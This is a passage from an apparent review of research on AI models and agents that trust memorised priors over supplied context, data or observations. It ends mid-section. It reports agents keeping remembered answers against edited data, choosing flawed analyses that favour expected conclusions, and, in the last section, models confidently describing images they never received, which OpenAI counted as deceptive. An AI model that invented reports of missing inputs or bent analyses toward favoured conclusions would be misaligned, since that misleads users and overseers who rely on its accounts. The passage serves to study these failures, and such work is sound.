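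Larger models gave remembered answers more often overall, partly because they had learned more. The smallest models seemed to defer to false statements about who wrote a book, but they could not name a single author correctly even without a false statement, so they had no correct answer to recall. Fouilhé and colleagues also gave every model plain text to continue, without the format that chatbots use, and allowed only ten tokens for the reply. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed chatbot would make the same error, though the sensitivity to wording is a reason to distrust any figure based on one prompt.

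### Facts that change after training

Documents are most useful when the world has changed since a model's training. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina were the champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before then has learned an answer that is now wrong, and only its context can correct it. Models also need context for today's date and the latest news, because their training always ends before they are used.

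These may also be the facts that are hardest to correct with a document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments by Marjanović and colleagues that measured how far a contrary passage moved a model's answer. Passages changed the models' answers about permanent facts more readily than their answers about facts that change often. The researchers had expected the opposite, because training text contains several versions of a changeable fact and a model should be less certain of any one.

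The effect is modest. Jeripity Venkata quotes a correlation with a magnitude of 0.27 between how changeable a fact was and how strongly models resisted the passage, which would account for about 7% of the variation. *Three Regimes* found across 450 questions that a subject's popularity predicted whether models followed the false sentence, but how often editors had revised its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, did not. However, most of those questions concerned permanent facts, such as who directed a film, and the edit counts covered the whole entry rather than the fact in question. Both results can be right if popularity determines how models treat permanent facts and changeability matters mainly for facts that change.

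### Failing to find a passage in a long document

A model that answers from memory after reading a long document may never have found the relevant sentence. Language models have long had trouble finding relevant text in long documents, even when nothing in the text contradicts their training. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that the models of the time used information near the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle. A year later, *One Thousand and One Pairs* tested ten models on true and false claims about 67 novels published too recently for the models to have memorised them. No open model did better than chance.

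In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle long inputs that also contradict their memory. For each of two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they collected 300 questions that the model always answered the same way. They inserted a passage that either agreed with that answer or contradicted it, then surrounded it with more and more irrelevant text. Both models did better when the passage agreed with their original answer. As the input grew longer, the gap for Llama widened to as much as ten points, and it gave remembered answers more often.

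Fu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory as the input grows. Their comparison cannot show why. Let *f* be the chance that the model finds the passage and *g* the chance that it follows the passage once it has found it. Then

share of answers that follow a contrary passage = *f* × *g*

When the passage agrees with the model's memory, the model can answer correctly whether or not it finds the passage, so that share stays near 100%. The gap between the two conditions is therefore about 1 − *f* × *g*. A model that always followed what it found but missed one passage in ten would show a gap of ten percentage points, even with no preference for memory.

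A better control puts an invented fact in the same place. The model has no memory of that fact, so the share of correct answers estimates *f*. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about invented facts correctly and follows the document on 60% of the contrary facts. Then *g* is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. The model missed a fifth of the passages and overrode a quarter of those it found. This calculation assumes that both kinds of fact are equally easy to find. Matching their length, wording and position helps make this true.

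Other results from the same study are mixed on whether the models failed to find the relevant text or relied on memory instead. In an ordinary search test, where a made-up sentence sits in a long irrelevant text, both models found the sentence at least 98% of the time. This makes search failure less likely, though such sentences tend to stand out and the questions were different. The study also tested STRING, a method that changes how a model represents distance in the text so that it can use faraway passages better. STRING improved answers that depended on the document, as one would expect if some of the earlier errors came from poor access to the text. But it also made the models pick wrong answers out of irrelevant documents when their memory was right, so it may have changed how much they rely on the document as well as how well they search it.

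Irrelevant text can also make a model less likely to answer from memory. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one to three irrelevant passages and no relevant one, using questions it had already answered from memory. It repeated its remembered answer less than 10% of the time and chose "uncertain" in most of the other cases. This result probably differs from the one in *Harnessing the Unseen* because ChatGPT was given "uncertain" as an option and the models in that paper were not.

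Moving a false statement further from the question can make a model more or less likely to follow it. Fouilhé and colleagues placed 128 tokens of text about plant cells between a sentence naming a false capital and the question. Pythia 2.8B followed the false sentence 93% of the time, up from 29% with no text in between. When the plant text came first and the false sentence immediately before the question, it did so only 41% of the time. The same filler between the sentence and the question had the opposite effect in other model families, cutting the rate by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 39 in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral base model. Weaker attention to distant text might explain these drops, but it cannot explain the increase in Pythia.

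When the filler consisted of true statements about other countries' capitals, a false sentence was usually least effective in the middle. With 512 tokens of filler, Pythia 1.4B followed the false sentence 8% of the time when it was in the middle and 30% of the time when it was at the start. This looks like models' known difficulty with using information in the middle of long inputs. But a list of true capitals may also prompt the model to recall another one, so this result again doesn't separate the two causes.

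*MemoReason* (2026) compares whole documents more cleanly than earlier tests, which often set real documents against unrelated fictional ones or rewrote passages so heavily that the evidence moved. It fills the same annotated templates with real or invented details, so both versions have the same structure and require the same reasoning. Models scored lower on the fictitious versions, which shows that memory had been helping them with the real ones. This does not show that memory overrode the text, because models have no remembered facts about an invented company or person that could conflict with it.

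### One changed detail in a famous book

Famous books are poor tests of reading because a model may be able to answer without the text. *PRELUDE* (2025), a test of long-document understanding, is therefore designed so that memory alone should not be enough to pass. Models can remember much of a book. The Decoder reported that Ahmed and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1, but it refused to continue after the first chapter, so the low figure does not show that it remembered less.

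A researcher can turn this weakness into a test by changing a detail. In the novel, the school train leaves from platform nine and three-quarters. Suppose the researcher changes this to six and three-quarters throughout and moves the hidden entrance to between platforms six and seven, then gives a model the whole book and asks which platform the train leaves from in this copy. If the model answers "nine and three-quarters", it is wrong, but the researcher can't tell from that answer whether it missed the altered sentences or overrode them.

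Two further tests can separate these causes. For one, the researcher adds an invented detail beside each mention of the platform, such as a guard in a green scarf, and asks for the colour. For the other, the researcher supplies only the altered page. Three imaginary models would answer as follows:

| Test | Finds the text and follows it | Finds the text but prefers memory | Misses text in long inputs |
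|---|---|---|---|
| Platform, whole altered book | Six and three-quarters | Nine and three-quarters | Nine and three-quarters |
| Colour of the scarf, whole altered book | Green | Green | Wrong, or "not stated" |
| Platform, altered page only | Six and three-quarters | Nine and three-quarters | Six and three-quarters |

A real model would be a mixture of these, so the researcher would need many altered and invented details to estimate *f* and *g* as before. The researcher could also ask the model to quote the sentence before answering. If it quotes "six" and then answers "nine", it has overridden the text. If it quotes "nine", the evidence is weaker, because the model could have recited the original sentence from memory.

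The alteration has to cover every mention of the original detail. Sun and colleagues describe experiments by Kortukov and colleagues in which models were more likely to keep a wrong remembered answer if it appeared anywhere in the document, even in passing. A single leftover "platform nine" could therefore make a model more likely to give the original answer. It would also make "nine" partly defensible, since the book would contradict itself.

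The researcher must also know which edition of the book the model has memorized. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), a model continued a Harry Potter book from its opening words. It wrote "Mommy" where the researchers' British copy had "Mummy", and its first chapter included a line missing from that copy. The line came from editions printed before 2004. The model was given only the opening, so it was not overriding a text it had been shown. In a reading test, though, a grader could easily mistake an accurate memory of another edition for random error.

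*LastingBench* (2025) automates the alteration for existing reading tests. It finds the passage on which an answer depends, writes several versions that contradict what the model has learned, and keeps the one that makes the question hardest for the model to predict. Its main purpose is to stop models from passing old tests from memory. The selection rule makes prior override harder to measure, because a passage can also make a question hard to predict by being confusing. The swapped names of 2021 had a similar problem, and fluent passages produced very different results.

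### Altered riddles

Models remember the solution to a famous riddle as well as its facts, and a small change to the wording can make that solution wrong. *Claude Fable 5* (3h4x, 2026) included three altered puzzles in a comparison of two Anthropic models.

The best-known example is the bat-and-ball riddle. In the original, the two cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because the bat then costs $1.05. In the altered version, the two still cost $1.10 together but the bat costs $1.00, so the ball costs 10 cents. A model that repeats the solution to the original riddle will answer 5 cents.

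Another is the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize lies behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door then wins two times in three. In 3h4x's version, the host opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a goat. The prize is behind the player's door with probability 1/3, and the host is then certain to reveal a goat. It is behind one of the other two doors with probability 2/3, but the host then reveals a goat only half the time. Each combination has probability 1/3, so switching wins half the time. The third puzzle asks for a measured amount of water from a set of jugs. It usually takes a long sequence of pourings, but this version can be solved in one step.

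A wrong answer is stronger evidence of recall on some puzzles than on others. A model that gives 2/3 for the random host may be recalling the famous solution, or it may have worked through the problem and made a common mistake. The bat and ball is a better test of recall, because the altered version needs only one subtraction and an answer of 5 cents has no other obvious source. But a model might also assume that the user misremembered the riddle and answer the original, which would be reasonable in conversation if the model mentions the assumption.

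Disguising the bat-and-ball riddle can help rule out poor reasoning as the cause of a model's failure. If the model fails on the original but solves the same problem about a lamp and a bulb with different prices, the familiar wording is the likely cause. Alam's board games follow similar logic, keeping the boards the same but reversing the rule.

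## Do agents follow the evidence from their tools and data?

Agents that analyse data often give the answer they would have given without it. When Zhang and Li tested Claude agents on a set of biology questions, the agents got 95% right with the data and 83% right without it. When the researchers changed the data to support a different answer, the agents followed the change in only 61% of runs. On ten questions about named genes, replacing the names with meaningless codes raised the share of runs that followed the change from 58% to 93%, so prior knowledge is probably the main cause of the failures on those questions. Agents also neglect evidence when they have no relevant prior, either because they cannot work out what the evidence implies or because they are following a plan that does not call for it.

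### Editing the data behind a question

Zhang and Li took their questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built on published studies of single cells. The data for each question are essentially a large table showing how active each gene is in each cell. A single calculation on the supplied data could settle 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions. Zhang and Li dropped four because the data did not support the benchmark's answer, which left 18.

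The right answer to each question comes from a calculation chosen in advance, called the reference statistic. If a question asks which type of cell a gene is most active in, the statistic is the gene's average activity in each type, and the right answer is the type with the highest average. The same calculation gives the right answer for an edited file, regardless of what biologists know about the gene.

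The researchers then made three edited versions of each dataset:

- To keep the evidence, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the donors.
- To remove it, they deleted the gene in question, took out one of the groups being compared, or made the candidate cell types equally common.
- To reverse it, they swapped the values of two genes, moved a gene's activity to another cell type, or thinned out one cell type until another was more common.

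The tests covered Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra in OpenAI's Codex, and Sonnet 5 again in Biomni, a biomedical research agent. Every run started afresh, with the same prompt and no web access. Each time, the agent gave its answer, its confidence and a judgement of whether the data supported the answer.

Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) combines the runs on the original, removed and reversed evidence:

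EGA = Pr[*a*(original) = *c* and (*a*(removed) ≠ *a*(original) or *flag*(removed)) and *a*(reversed) = *c′*]

Here *a* is the agent's answer on a given version, *c* is the correct answer on the original data, and *c′* is the answer the reversed data support. *Flag* means the agent said that the data could not settle the question. Pr is the share of matched runs that meet all the conditions.

A single run cannot supply this figure, because agents that would respond differently to edited data can behave identically on the original.

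### The PECAM1 question

One question is which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells" (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the benchmark's answer is PECAM1.

The reference statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 has the largest difference in the original file, and shuffling the file leaves the difference unchanged. Deleting PECAM1 makes its statistic impossible to compute, so the data no longer settle the question. Swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell gives PAX7 the largest difference. The 16 runs fell into three groups:

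| Version of the data | Answer the data support | Haiku 4.5 (3 runs) | GPT-5.6 Terra (2 runs) | All other runs (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Shuffled | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| PECAM1 deleted | None | PECAM1, but reported that the data could not settle it | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | PAX7 | PAX7 | PECAM1 |

After the deletion, Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose it as "the only option left". The inference is sound because the other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types. But it relies on what Opus already knew about those genes, so it would have led to the same answer even if the file had been empty.

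All 16 runs were correct on the original data, but only Haiku's three runs met every condition, so evidence-grounded accuracy on this question was 19%. Under the benchmark's own scoring, all 16 runs get full marks after the deletion. After the swap, the 11 runs that ignored the change get full marks and the five that followed it get zero.

### Results across the 18 questions

| Agent | Correct with data (%) | Correct without data (%) | Reported that evidence was missing (%) | Followed reversed evidence (%) | Evidence-grounded accuracy (%) |
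|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100 | Not tested | 28 | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude Code agents averaged 41% on evidence-grounded accuracy, down from 95%. Random variation between runs cannot explain the drop, because shuffling the data changed the agents' answers no more often than rerunning the agents did.

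When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents reported the problem in 35% of runs, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the evidence was reversed, they kept the original answer in 30% of runs, and in another 9% they switched to some other answer or gave none.

Haiku was the least accurate agent on the original data but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead is an artefact of the formula, which gives credit for any change of answer after the evidence disappears, even a switch to another unsupported option. Under a stricter version that requires the agent to report that the evidence is missing, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

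The sample is small, and the researchers built and checked every edit by hand. The 95% interval for how often Opus follows reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%, so the differences between agents are uncertain. The broader finding is firmer because all six agents lost more than a third of their accuracy under the combined test.

The multiple-choice format also accounts for much of the apparent failure when evidence is missing, because an agent that finds the key gene missing still has to choose an answer. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with missing evidence, and credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. They never chose it on intact data. When the evidence was reversed, the extra option lowered credit for the original answer only from 30% to 21%, so forced choice explains little of the agents'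 behaviour in those runs.

### Hiding the gene names

An agent might keep its original answer because it cannot analyse the altered file properly. To test this, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the questions that named genes with a code such as G21386, in both the data and the text. The numbers stayed the same, so the calculation was no harder, but the agents could no longer use a gene's name to recall what they knew about it.

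For the Claude agents, the results changed as follows:

| Measure | Real gene names (%) | Codes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87 | 27 |
| Correct with data | 94 | 91 |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58 | 93 |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39 | 69 |

Accuracy without data fell almost to the 25% expected by chance with four options, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents could do the analysis, and they nearly always accepted its result when they had no answer to remember. The two GPT models changed in the same way, Sol from 53% to 93% and Terra from 53% to 87%.

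Agents still worked by elimination despite the codes. When the key gene was missing, they checked the other three, found that none fitted and chose the fourth.

One comparison in the study seems to contradict this explanation, but it is too weak to outweigh an experiment that changed the names and kept the numbers the same. If priors compete with the data, agents should follow reversed evidence less often on questions they can answer from memory. Across all 18 questions, they followed it in 62% of the runs where the model had been right without data and in 57% of the other runs. Those other runs come mostly from three questions. Claude agents followed the reversal every time on two of them and never on the third, a question that allows a second defensible analysis.

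The experiment still cannot show that memory alone keeps the agents from following the data. Hiding the gene names removes remembered answers, but it also removes a reason to distrust the data, because an agent can use a gene's name to judge whether a result is normal. For example, PAX7 is a marker of muscle stem cells. If it appears to mark the lining of blood vessels instead, an agent that recognises the name has grounds to suspect a labelling error, while an agent that sees only G21386 does not.

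### Were the agents right to distrust the data?

Agents sometimes tell the user when they rely on prior knowledge over the data. In one test, researchers altered the data so that the gene RHO, which is normally active in the eye's rod cells, appeared to be active in cone cells instead. Sonnet 5 found the gene far more active in cones and correctly concluded that the data column "looks mis-annotated". It answered "rods" and told the user that the answer came "from known biology, not from the RHO data".

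Zhang and Li give three reasons to doubt that the agents were simply being careful about suspicious data. First, most runs that kept the original answer mentioned no conflict. Second, some reversals, such as a shift in the proportions of different cells, look biologically ordinary and give a scientist little reason for suspicion, yet the agents followed those only slightly more often, in 67% of runs. Third, the distrust was selective. Agents questioned labels when the data contradicted the expected answer, whereas a careful analyst would check the labels either way.

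A better defence of the agents is based on how the questions are worded. A question about which gene "was used" to identify a cell type is about a published study, so the correct answer is still PECAM1 even if the file is changed. As with the faulty thermometer, whether the answer is wrong depends on whether the task is to report the data or to describe the world.

The agents' reports suggest that many of them noticed the difference. Agents claimed that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of runs where they kept the original answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of runs where they followed the reversal. BAISBench scores only the answer, so a user who relied on its format would not see how well the agent said the data supported it.

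Zhang and Li also used four synthetic genetics problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, where an agent has little prior knowledge to draw on. In one, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference between patients and controls at 1.87. When the researchers swapped the two groups, its estimate became −1.87. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so the grader marked both answers wrong, even though the agent had followed the data exactly. Across the four problems, the Claude agents were limited by the precision of their analysis. Their answers changed in step with the data 53% of the time, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%).

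### Choosing the analysis that gives the expected result

The evidence in Zhang and Li's questions requires only one calculation. Real datasets can usually be analyzed in several ways, and a prior can influence which one an agent chooses. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents identical numbers under different labels. In the medical task, the agents had to decide from 20,000 synthetic health records whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labeled as alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or an unnamed "exposure X". Yang had measured the agents' priors separately, and all four thought alcohol was the most likely cause and the vaccine the least likely.

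In these records, the exposure nearly doubled the odds of cancer, with an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9 after adjusting for patients' characteristics before the exposure. Adjusting for follow-up visits and medication use recorded after the exposure shrinks the estimate and can hide the harm. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently found harm when the exposure was labeled as alcohol but not when it was labeled as the vaccine.

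A Bayesian analyst could also reach different conclusions from the same numbers by starting from different priors. To distinguish this from biased analysis, Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure had no effect and the mistaken adjustment made it look harmful. The right method was the same in both datasets, but the mistake shifted the results in opposite directions. The table shows how often each agent chose an analysis with the mistaken adjustment.

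| Agent | Real harm, alcohol (%) | Real harm, vaccine (%) | No effect, alcohol (%) | No effect, vaccine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 | 72 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini and GLM made the mistake more often when it brought the result closer to what they expected for that label. If the cause were a belief that alcohol and vaccines call for different methods, the gap between the labels would have been the same in both datasets. Yang calls this pattern suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, which means searching for or judging evidence in a way that protects a favoured conclusion. The evidence for Opus comes only from the first dataset, because Opus never chose the mistaken analysis in the second.

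Opus also worked longer on unwelcome results. After first fitting the correct model to the harmful data, it ran on average about one further command when the data were labeled as alcohol and between four and five when they were labeled as the vaccine. Extra checks on a surprising result are good practice, so Opus's mistake was the analysis it settled on.

Clearer instructions reduced the problem for GLM-5.2. It found harm in 12% of vaccine runs under the original prompt, 28% when the prompt specified that the question was about the total effect, and 46% when the prompt also pointed out which measurements came after the exposure. It found harm in 100% of alcohol runs under all three prompts. Yang found weaker effects in the same direction in tasks about election fraud and military forecasting. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no conclusions stayed nearly constant in two of the three areas, apparently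 because it often applied one rule regardless of the result.

The priors in Yang's study came from training, but assigned beliefs can have a similar effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that in politics, public health, psychology and biology, agents told to adopt opposing views often drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

### Failures without a competing prior

Agents can also misread evidence when they have no relevant facts to recall. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, built 60 artificial organisms, each with 20 genes under invented names and one hidden fault. An agent could raise, lower or block any gene and watch the effect on three visible traits. It then had to name the fault and propose a repair.

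Seven models ran 420 sessions. In 53 of the organisms, the available experiments were enough to identify the fault. When more than one fault seemed possible at first and an experiment could rule out an alternative, the agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those. One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result pointed to the true fault instead, but after 14 more experiments the agent still blamed G008.

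To find out where the reasoning failed, the researchers gave the models complete records of earlier sessions. When the record also listed two possible faults and the predicted result of every experiment under each, the models picked the right fault 88 to 100% of the time. Without the predictions, they picked it 51 to 74% of the time. They could find the decisive result and compare it with a prediction, but they struggled to work out the prediction themselves.

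This may instead explain some cases where agents neglect evidence and appear to be following their priors. It does not fit Zhang and Li's results well, because their agents followed reversed evidence 93% of the time once the names were removed. Their questions only required agents to compare averages, whereas the artificial organisms required them to reason through an unknown network. An agent working on a hard problem could have both weaknesses.

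A raw count of ignored results is weak evidence that priors override observation. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs by agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all since overtaken by newer models. A language model labelled the steps in the agents' reasoning. Agents gathered a result and carried on without using it in 68% of the runs, and they revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%. Unused results were most common, at 82% of runs, in routine work such as setting up a simulation, where many results may need no response.

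### Belief before and after an observation

An agent forms expectations as it acts, and these can override what it sees next. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, using ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text. In their example, an agent looking for a knife reads that there is one on a countertop, reasons that it still needs to find a knife, and searches elsewhere.

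The researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent's next thought ignored what it had just observed. The agents had learned the household tasks from demonstrations or by trial and error. To measure their beliefs, the researchers added a yes/no question to the agent's history, such as whether a key is in a box, and read the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word. The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". They then corrected for any general tendency to answer "yes" to that question:

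belief value = truth × [(yes − no, with history) − (yes − no, without history)]

Truth is +1 if the correct answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", so the belief value is positive when the belief is correct and negative when it is wrong. For example, if there is a knife on the countertop, the correct answer is "yes". If "yes" scores 2 points below "no" with the history and 1 point above it without, the belief value is −2 − 1 = −3, which means the history has pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

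They took the measurement three times:

1. Before the action, the value was near zero, so the agent had no firm view.
2. After the action but before its result, the value was strongly negative. The agent had formed a confident and wrong expectation of what it would find.
3. After the observation, the value rose slightly but stayed negative.

Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia, an agent's failure to revise its belief about the environment after an observation that contradicts it. The second measurement is the most informative because it shows that the agent already held the mistaken belief before the observation arrived. The third was almost certain to be negative, because the researchers had chosen cases in which the agent's next thought ignored the observation, and in a separate check the probe matched the agent's next thought more than 90% of the time.

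A long history was not the main cause of belief inertia. When the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, so that the observation was easy to find, 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia.

The researchers then added a true description of the household to the history. The belief values became positive and the agents completed more of the tasks, so they could act on the right information. But the description also repeated the key fact plainly just before the decision, so it may have helped by drawing attention to that fact. Either way, the agents had failed to use an observation that they could have used. In another experiment, the researchers had agents write down what they expected, compare it with the observation and update their belief in words. This also made the belief values positive.

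The trained agents used small models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and every observation was text. The cases were also selected, so they cannot show how common belief inertia is in other agents.

### Planted solutions that agents ignore

Agents may also ignore useful discoveries that don't contradict their beliefs. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three agent benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench (software repairs), the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld (simulated everyday apps), the help page listed a command that would return the solution.

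The researchers recorded how often an agent came across the solution and how often it opened, ran or requested it. For the three main models, the ranges were:

| Benchmark | Came across the solution (% of runs) | Tried to use it (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81 | 37–50 |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98 | 6–17 |
| AppWorld | 91–100 | 0.3–6 |

The researchers had GLM-4.7, one of the three main models, review what it and GPT-OSS-120B had written after each missed opportunity, and it found no case where an agent suspected a trap. In SWE-Bench, at least 96% of those runs never mentioned the file. The agents could also use the solution when told to. When instructed to find and run the file, GPT-OSS-120B did so in 95% of Terminal-Bench runs, up from 37%. The file's name made almost no difference.

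The agents may also have learned that copying a ready-made solution is cheating. In at most 5% of the missed opportunities, they wrote that they preferred their own approach, but a trained habit may not show up in what a model writes.

A fixed plan explains these results better than a prior about the facts. The agents had no belief that the file contradicted. They were looking for particular information, found it, and passed over the rest. Several results fit this account:

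- When the researchers interrupted GPT-OSS-120B at the moment of discovery and asked whether anything it had seen might be relevant, its use of the solution in Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53%.
- More reasoning helped. Among runs that came across the solution, the share that used it rose from 18% at the lowest reasoning setting to 46% at the highest.
- Adding a dedicated editing tool made agents less likely to use a solution they had found, even though it improved their overall performance in SWE-Bench. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing straight away instead of looking around.

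Such a plan is a product of training and, loosely speaking, contains an expectation about what matters in a task. But ignoring an unexpected opportunity is not strictly prior override, because the agent does not choose an expected answer over a contrary observation.

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks that agents could solve and changed something the solution relied on, such as where a resource was or how a tool behaved. The tasks remained solvable, but the agents did substantially worse. They often came across evidence of the change but didn't work out its cause or revise their strategy.

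### The tea that did not exist

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a clear case of an agent acting on outdated or misplaced knowledge. A developer had set up Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the original Pokémon games, Red and Blue, in which a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard instead wants an item called Tea, which does not exist in the originals. Gemini repeatedly acted as though it needed Tea and spent many hours trying to find it or hand it over.

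This kind of error is hard to correct because no single observation proves that an item does not exist. Suppose a player is 95% sure that the Tea exists and thinks it equally likely to be in any of 20 places. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it exists is still about 90% after ten empty places, and 49% after 19. So a long search can be reasonable for a player who starts out confident, as long as the player remembers where it has looked.

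Gemini's own notes could make such errors worse. According to the Gemini report, false statements about the game sometimes spread through the agent's goals and summaries, a problem known as context poisoning. The error was then in the context as well as in the weights, so the agent reread it at later steps and could pursue an impossible goal for a long time.

In a second run, the developer told Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Gemini avoided several confusions with other Pokémon games. But the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge, which, according to the report, may have slowed it down at a few critical points.

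Other models have shown similar behaviour in Pokémon Red. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games, OpenAI's o3-mini scored zero after repeatedly walking down the screen, probably because it wrongly assumed the exit was there.

Familiar games make it hard to tell how much an agent has learned from playing. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) therefore uses new text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, and working hard does not. Agents could learn these rules from experience but struggled to turn them into an effective strategy.

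## What do models report when an expected input is missing?

Models often report on inputs they never received. In tests published in 2026, leading vision-language models gave confident answers about missing images more than 60% of the time. Agents usually report a tool failure when the tool returns an error message, but they are more likely to make up an answer when the failed call looks successful.

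A missing observation is a different problem from a contradictory one. In Bayes' rule, evidence with no bearing on a claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the prior odds unchanged. A model with no photograph of a dog should therefore still expect the dog to have four legs, but it would be wrong to report that it saw them. Zhang and Li's agents came close to this mistake when they kept their answers after the researchers deleted the key gene, but the agents still had the rest of the dataset.

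An invented report does not by itself show that the model is lying. The prompt may have implied that the input had arrived, or left the model no way to decline. Showing that the model knowingly invented the report requires further evidence, such as reasoning in which it noted that the input was missing.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent leading models 200 questions about images without attaching any images. The questions covered 20 subjects, from X-rays to number plates, and came with no other instructions. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning the missing image or expressing any doubt.

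The researchers call this the mirage effect. The invented details were specific and varied between models. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate and exactly 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 graded the answers, checking only whether they mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. A confident one-word answer would therefore count as a mirage even if it described nothing.

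A question about "this X-ray" already implies that there is one, and other wording can mislead a model further. An instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate at which most models answered as if they had an image to between 90 and 100%. A line saying that one file was attached also raised it sharply. The companies' chat products normally noticed missing images more often than the same models did through the API, but not when the prompt included the line about an attachment.

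Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. The model reported diseases more often than normal findings, and urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses. Every prompt listed an attachment, so the test is closer to an upload that fails after the software has recorded it than to a user forgetting to attach a file.

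Models make similar errors when given blank or unrelated images. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found that 14 vision-language models answered anyway in 57 to 75% of such cases. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, found rates of 45 to 88% across ten models. These errors are closer to prior override, because a black rectangle does contradict the expectation of an X-ray. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had the image that the question makes most likely. Since image collections favour noteworthy pictures, this would explain the excess of diseases, but the researchers assume this mechanism and do not demonstrate it.

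Some models do much better. OpenAI removed the images from a test about charts for the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. It classed 87% of o3's answers as deceptive, but only 9% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. OpenAI had rewarded that version in training for admitting when an input was missing. GPT-5 still produced mirages in the Stanford tests, so the training may not carry over to other questions and settings.

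OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images, partly because some prompts set strict rules such as "Only output an integer". A model that obeys such a rule cannot report that the image is missing. OpenAI calls an answer deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, but the published deception rates do not show how often the reasoning had noted the missing image, so they do not establish how often the model knew it was inventing an answer.

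### Visual tests without the images

Models can also score well on visual tests without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six tests, first with the images and then without them. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their original accuracy. The table shows results for three models on three of the tests, with accuracy without images listed first and with images second.

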